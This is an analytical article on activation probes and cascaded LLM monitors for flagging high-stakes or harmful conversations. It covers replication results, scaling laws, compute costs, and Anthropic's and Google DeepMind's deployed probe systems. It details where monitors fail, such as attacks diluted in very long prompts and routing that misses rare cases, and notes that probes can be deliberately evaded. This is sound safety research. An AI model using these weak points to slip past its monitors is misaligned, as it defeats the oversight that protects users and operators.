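In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio published results for an attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with part of the study's synthetic data. The probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out synthetic messages but only 0.755 on real conversations from Anthropic HH-RLHF, where the original 70B probe had about 0.95. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 7% of high-stakes cases. A simpler mean-pooling probe had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.774.

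Bajwa and Poesio think the most plausible cause is the size of the model, and they cite the original study's 8B, 27B and 70B scores in support. But those scores weaken this explanation. A drop from 0.95 to 0.755 on one of six datasets would lower the six-dataset mean by about 0.033, while the original 8B probe's mean was only 0.029 below the 70B probe's. Size alone could therefore explain the drop only if the original 8B probe did worse than the 70B probe on this one dataset and slightly better, on average, on the other five.

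The two studies also differed in other ways:

| | McKenzie and colleagues | Bajwa and Poesio |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 8,000 messages | 1,500 messages per class |
| Precision of the monitored model | no 8-bit compression reported | 8-bit |
| Layer | 31 of 80 on the 70B model | 20 of 32 |
| How they chose the layer | accuracy of a trained probe | AUROC of a probe based on the difference between class averages |
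| Tokens the probe uses | all, including the chat template's markers | only the words of the conversation |
| Training | small batches, with early stopping | all data at once for 200 updates, no early stopping |

The smaller training set is unlikely to be the cause, because Checkervarty's high-stakes probes stopped improving noticeably after 110 to 170 examples. The layer is a more likely cause, since Bajwa and Poesio chose it by the AUROC of a different kind of probe on synthetic text, and it is much deeper in the network than the original probe's layer. Removing the template markers could also matter, because they made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and their activations can carry information about the text before them. No one has yet changed these settings one at a time, so the cause is still unknown. The result shows that a probe can look almost perfect on synthetic data and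 still fail on real conversations.

Research on other safety tasks gives a rough idea of how much model size should matter. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models with 32 to a million labels each. They measured probe error, E, which is 1 minus the AUROC. With plenty of labels, the error fell steadily as models grew:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants that depend on the task, the model family and the type of probe. For probes that detect false statements, each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 to 0.93, depending on the family.

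A second formula adds the number of labels, D, and a further constant, B:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

With no labels, the error is 0.5, which is chance. With more labels, it falls towards E(N), and faster for larger models. On the same task, the error took about 8,200 labels to fall halfway to E(N) for a 0.5B model and about 240 for a 72B model. When Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to a family's smaller models, the formulas predicted the error on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

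Their six tasks covered false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, but not stakes detection. Their test examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples, whereas the high-stakes probes were tested on datasets they weren't trained on. The constants therefore don't transfer directly, but the slopes are still useful for comparison.

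In the original study, the error fell from 0.113 on the 8B Llama model to 0.084 on the 70B one, a factor of about 0.91 per doubling of model size, which is within Wu and Wei's range. If Bajwa and Poesio's probe differed from the original only in model size, the error on Anthropic HH-RLHF would have to fall from 0.245 to 0.05 over the same range of sizes, a factor of about 0.60 per doubling. This drop is much steeper than in any of the five model families on the false-statement task.

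## Compute cost and the probe as a first filter

The best LLM monitor ranks conversations slightly better than the probe, so the case for the probe depends on how little compute it needs. McKenzie and colleagues claim that it uses about a millionth of the compute of medium-sized LLM monitors.

### Where the factor of a million comes from

They count compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers. If a Llama monitor has N parameters, m layers and a residual stream of d numbers, reading a conversation of S tokens takes about

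S · (2N + 2mdS) FLOPs.

The first term covers one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The second covers attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. McKenzie et al. drop the second term because it is small for their texts, which have at most 4,000 tokens. At that length, it would add about 7% for Llama-3.1-8B. That leaves 2N FLOPs per token, compared with the 2 × 8,192 they give for the attention probe.

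| Classifier | FLOPs per token | Multiple of the probe's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 16,384 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁹ | 120,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 980,000 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 8.5 million |

The claimed million-fold saving in compute is relative to the 8B monitor. However, the paper's FLOP count for the probe is too low by its own convention. It counts a multiplication and an addition as two FLOPs, so a dot product with 8,192 weights takes 16,384 FLOPs. The attention probe needs two dot products per token, one for the concept score and one for the attention score. Correcting the count halves the ratio to about 490,000, which makes no practical difference.

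However, the ratio is a poor guide to how much compute an operator would save. An 8B monitor that reads every conversation adds about 11% to the compute that Llama-3.3-70B needs to process the same tokens, so replacing the monitor with a probe can save at most that 11%. Replacing a 70B monitor would save about as much compute as the monitored model uses to read the conversation.

The saving also assumes that obtaining the activations takes no extra compute, because the monitored model has to process the conversation anyway. Running Llama-3.3-70B only to supply the probe would take about nine times as much compute as the 8B monitor, or about 3.4 times as much if the run stopped at layer 31 of 80, where the probe reads. The probe therefore saves compute compared with the 8B monitor only for someone who already runs the model and has access to its activations.

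An LLM monitor could also reuse some of the model's computation. McKenzie et al.'s compute estimate for prompted Llama-3.3-70B includes processing the whole conversation again, because the monitor's instructions change the format of the text. They note that an operator could instead leave the conversation unchanged and add a question about the stakes at the end, but they don't know how much this would affect accuracy. For an 800-token conversation, a 40-token question would take about a twentieth of the compute of a full reading. That is still far more than a probe uses, but much less than the table lists for this monitor, the most accurate in the study.

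### The cascade

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor in a cascade, which works as follows:

1. The probe scores every conversation.
2. The system ranks the scores and selects the k% of conversations closest to the median. With k = 40, these are the ones between the 30th and 70th percentiles.
3. An LLM monitor scores the selected conversations.
4. Each selected conversation gets the average of its two scores, and the others keep the probe's score.

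A conversation with a probe score of 0.4 and an LLM score of 0.9, for example, ends up with 0.65.

The aim is to use the LLM monitor where the probe is least certain, which is at the score where high and low stakes are equally likely. That score would be 0.5 if the probe were well calibrated, but the probes' scores are usually too low, so it tends to be below 0.5. An operator can't locate it without labelled conversations, but can easily find the median of recent scores.

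The probes' calibration was especially poor on Mental Health and MTS Dialog. McKenzie et al. attribute the MTS Dialog result to the small number of examples. On Mental Health, where accuracy was also low, they conclude that the probes didn't robustly learn what high stakes means. Most LLM monitors were relatively poorly calibrated too. Poor calibration weakens the case for averaging the two scores, which assumes that a 0.7 from the probe means roughly the same as a 0.7 from the LLM. Still, median selection combined with averaging consistently beat the alternatives they tried, including sending the conversations with the highest or lowest probe scores to the LLM monitor and replacing the probe's score with the LLM's.

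A cascade that sent 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned 8B monitor was as accurate as running the monitor on all of them. This reduces compute by a factor of 2.5, far less than the factor of a million from using the probe alone, because the monitor still accounts for almost all of the compute. The saving therefore depends almost entirely on the share of conversations sent to the monitor. Even a probe that used a thousand times as much compute would add only about 0.3% to the cascade's total.

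Several cascades were more accurate than either the probe or the second monitor alone. This was true even when the second monitor was fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which is less accurate than the probe, so the two must make somewhat different mistakes. But adding prompted Gemma-3-1B made the results much worse than those of the probe alone. No cascade beat prompted Llama-3.3-70B run on every input, although some came close with a fraction of the compute.

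### What changes when high stakes are rare

Half of the conversations in the test sets are high-stakes, so a perfect probe would score every high-stakes conversation above the median score and every low-stakes one below it. This makes the median a very good place to look for uncertain cases. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the boundary would be at the 99th percentile, and the median would fall among low-stakes conversations.

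Suppose an operator has 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are high-stakes, and the best probe catches 43% of those at a 1% false positive rate, as it did in the study. It raises 430 correct alarms and 990 false ones. These 1,420 conversations have the highest scores, so they all lie above the 98th percentile. A cascade with k = 40 would send 40,000 conversations to the LLM monitor, but none of these 1,420. The monitor might find some of the 570 high-stakes conversations that the probe missed, but it would not remove any of the 990 false alarms.

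McKenzie and colleagues write in their LessWrong summary that the cascade can tolerate many false positives from the probe if most of them fall in the uncertain region that gets a second check. In this example, none of the false positives fall in that region.

McKenzie et al. say they wouldn't recommend this routing for a deployed system, but for a different reason. In their experiment, the final task is to decide whether a conversation is high-stakes. In practice, an operator would use that decision to choose conversations for a further check, such as whether the model is deceiving the user, and it would make little sense to choose the ones whose stakes are most uncertain.

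Sending the highest-scoring conversations to the second monitor suits that purpose better. If the monitor read only the 1,420 conversations that raised alarms, it would use 1.4% of the compute needed to read everything, but it could not catch the 570 cases the probe missed. The operator can catch more of them by lowering the probe's threshold. McKenzie and colleagues consider a false positive rate of 20% to 40% reasonable when an alarm only triggers another check, and the probes catch substantially more high-stakes cases at those rates. In the example, the second monitor would then read between about 20,000 and 41,000 conversations, reducing its compute by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 5 compared with reading everything.

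### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this kind of routing on requests for help with biological weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, passed an input to a large classifier only if its first-stage score exceeded a threshold, and treated everything else as harmless. They calculated the cost as

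C = C₁ + f · C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of harmless inputs that reach the second. They left harmful inputs out of the formula because they assumed that these make up a negligible share of real traffic.

Their best probe for this purpose keeps a moving average of the token scores and uses its highest value, so a long harmless context doesn't dilute the score of a short dangerous passage. On its own, it did at least as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. As a first stage, it reduced the compute used by the whole system more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The compute figures are only illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

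The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), began as a cascade without probes. A language model about a third the size of the second-stage classifier read every conversation and passed on about 10%. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each conversation it reads, the first stage uses 0.33 units per conversation and the second adds an average of 0.10, so screening accounts for about 77% of the total. Using a probe for the first stage instead removes nearly all of the screening compute.

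Their final system uses a probe as its first stage and needs an eighth as much compute as the cascade without probes. The United Nations University article *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the probe passes on about 5.5% of conversations. If the second stage still uses 1 unit of compute, the average falls from 0.43 to 0.055 units, which matches the eightfold saving.

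The second stage combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score, weighted 55% and 45% respectively, according to UNU. McKenzie and colleagues' cascade also combines the two scores, and Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that the combination can do better than either score alone.

In a trial on real traffic, the 2026 system flagged 0.05% of conversations. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to compute, down from 23.7% for the company's first classifiers. These figures are more informative for an operator than the million-fold ratio because they include the second stage.

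### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitored Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Most were trained only on short prompts, then tested on both short and long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, over a thousand times the average conversation length in any of the high-stakes test sets.

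The table shows results for some of the paper's monitors. The last column is a weighted average over all nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Monitor | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
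| Attention in sliding windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the ordinary attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts but missed nearly nine in ten long attacks, although they write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs. The missed attacks are what one would expect if a weighted average dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

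They propose new pooling rules to prevent this. MultiMax learns several scoring vectors, finds the highest-scoring token for each and adds up those scores. The sliding-window rule is McKenzie and colleagues' max of rolling means, but with an attention-weighted average in each 10-token window. Both rules catch most long attacks, though MultiMax raises many more false alarms. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

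Attention pooling takes little compute at these lengths. The system only keeps two running totals, one of the unnormalised attention weights and one of those weights multiplied by the token scores. It updates both totals with each new token and divides the second by the first to get the probe's score. Compute therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the probe can give a score at any point in the text.

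Kramár et al. set two thresholds for their cascade. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its probe score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one, and sends the rest to an LLM monitor. To find the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to the LLM, then move prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, always choosing the step that adds the least error per LLM call saved. Unlike the median method, this requires labelled examples, but it reserves the LLM for the scores where relying on the probe would add the most error.

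The best cascade used Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases and made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone. An appendix lists the share as about 3% for the same setting. McKenzie et al. also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the compute saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. Both companies' systems show that a probe can work as a first filter at commercial scale, though neither detects high stakes in McKenzie and colleagues' sense. Probes remain vulnerable to deliberate evasion, so McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions.

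### A new probe for each model

A probe works only with the model it was trained on. Another model may have more or fewer activations per token, and even if the number is the same, a given position in the activation vector can mean something different. An operator who switches models therefore has to collect new activations, choose a layer, and train and test another probe.

Most of the work of moving a stakes probe to a new model is easy. The labels describe the text, so the operator can reuse them and run the same training messages through the new model, and training the probe is quick. Checking that the new probe works on real conversations is harder, as the weak replication on Llama-3.1-8B showed.

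Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, published a possible way round this. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. Instead of using a text's activations directly, the probe uses the angle between them and each anchor's activations:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)),

where u and v are the two activation vectors, each joining the activations from all of the model's layers. With 600 anchors, every model produces 600 numbers per text, whatever its size. A probe trained on one model's angles can then run on another's without new labels.

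On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their original AUROC's margin above chance (0.5). At 85%, a probe that scored 0.95 on its own model would score about 0.88 on another. In one test, Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a separate safety classifier would call a model's response unsafe. The AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on the other, even though they had selected the source probe that transferred best among the other models. Some transfers failed even though a probe trained directly on the new model could detect the property well. Bakker and Louizos did not test probes that detect high-stakes conversations.

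Making a probe portable also removes much of the compute saving. The safety test compared every token of the response with all 600 anchors. On Llama-3.3-70B, each comparison would involve 80 × 8,192 activations, so the dot products alone would take about 8 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token. An 8B monitor would use only about 20 times as much compute as the portable probe. If an operator can label data and train a new probe on the new model, that probe needs less compute to run than the portable one and is probably more accurate.
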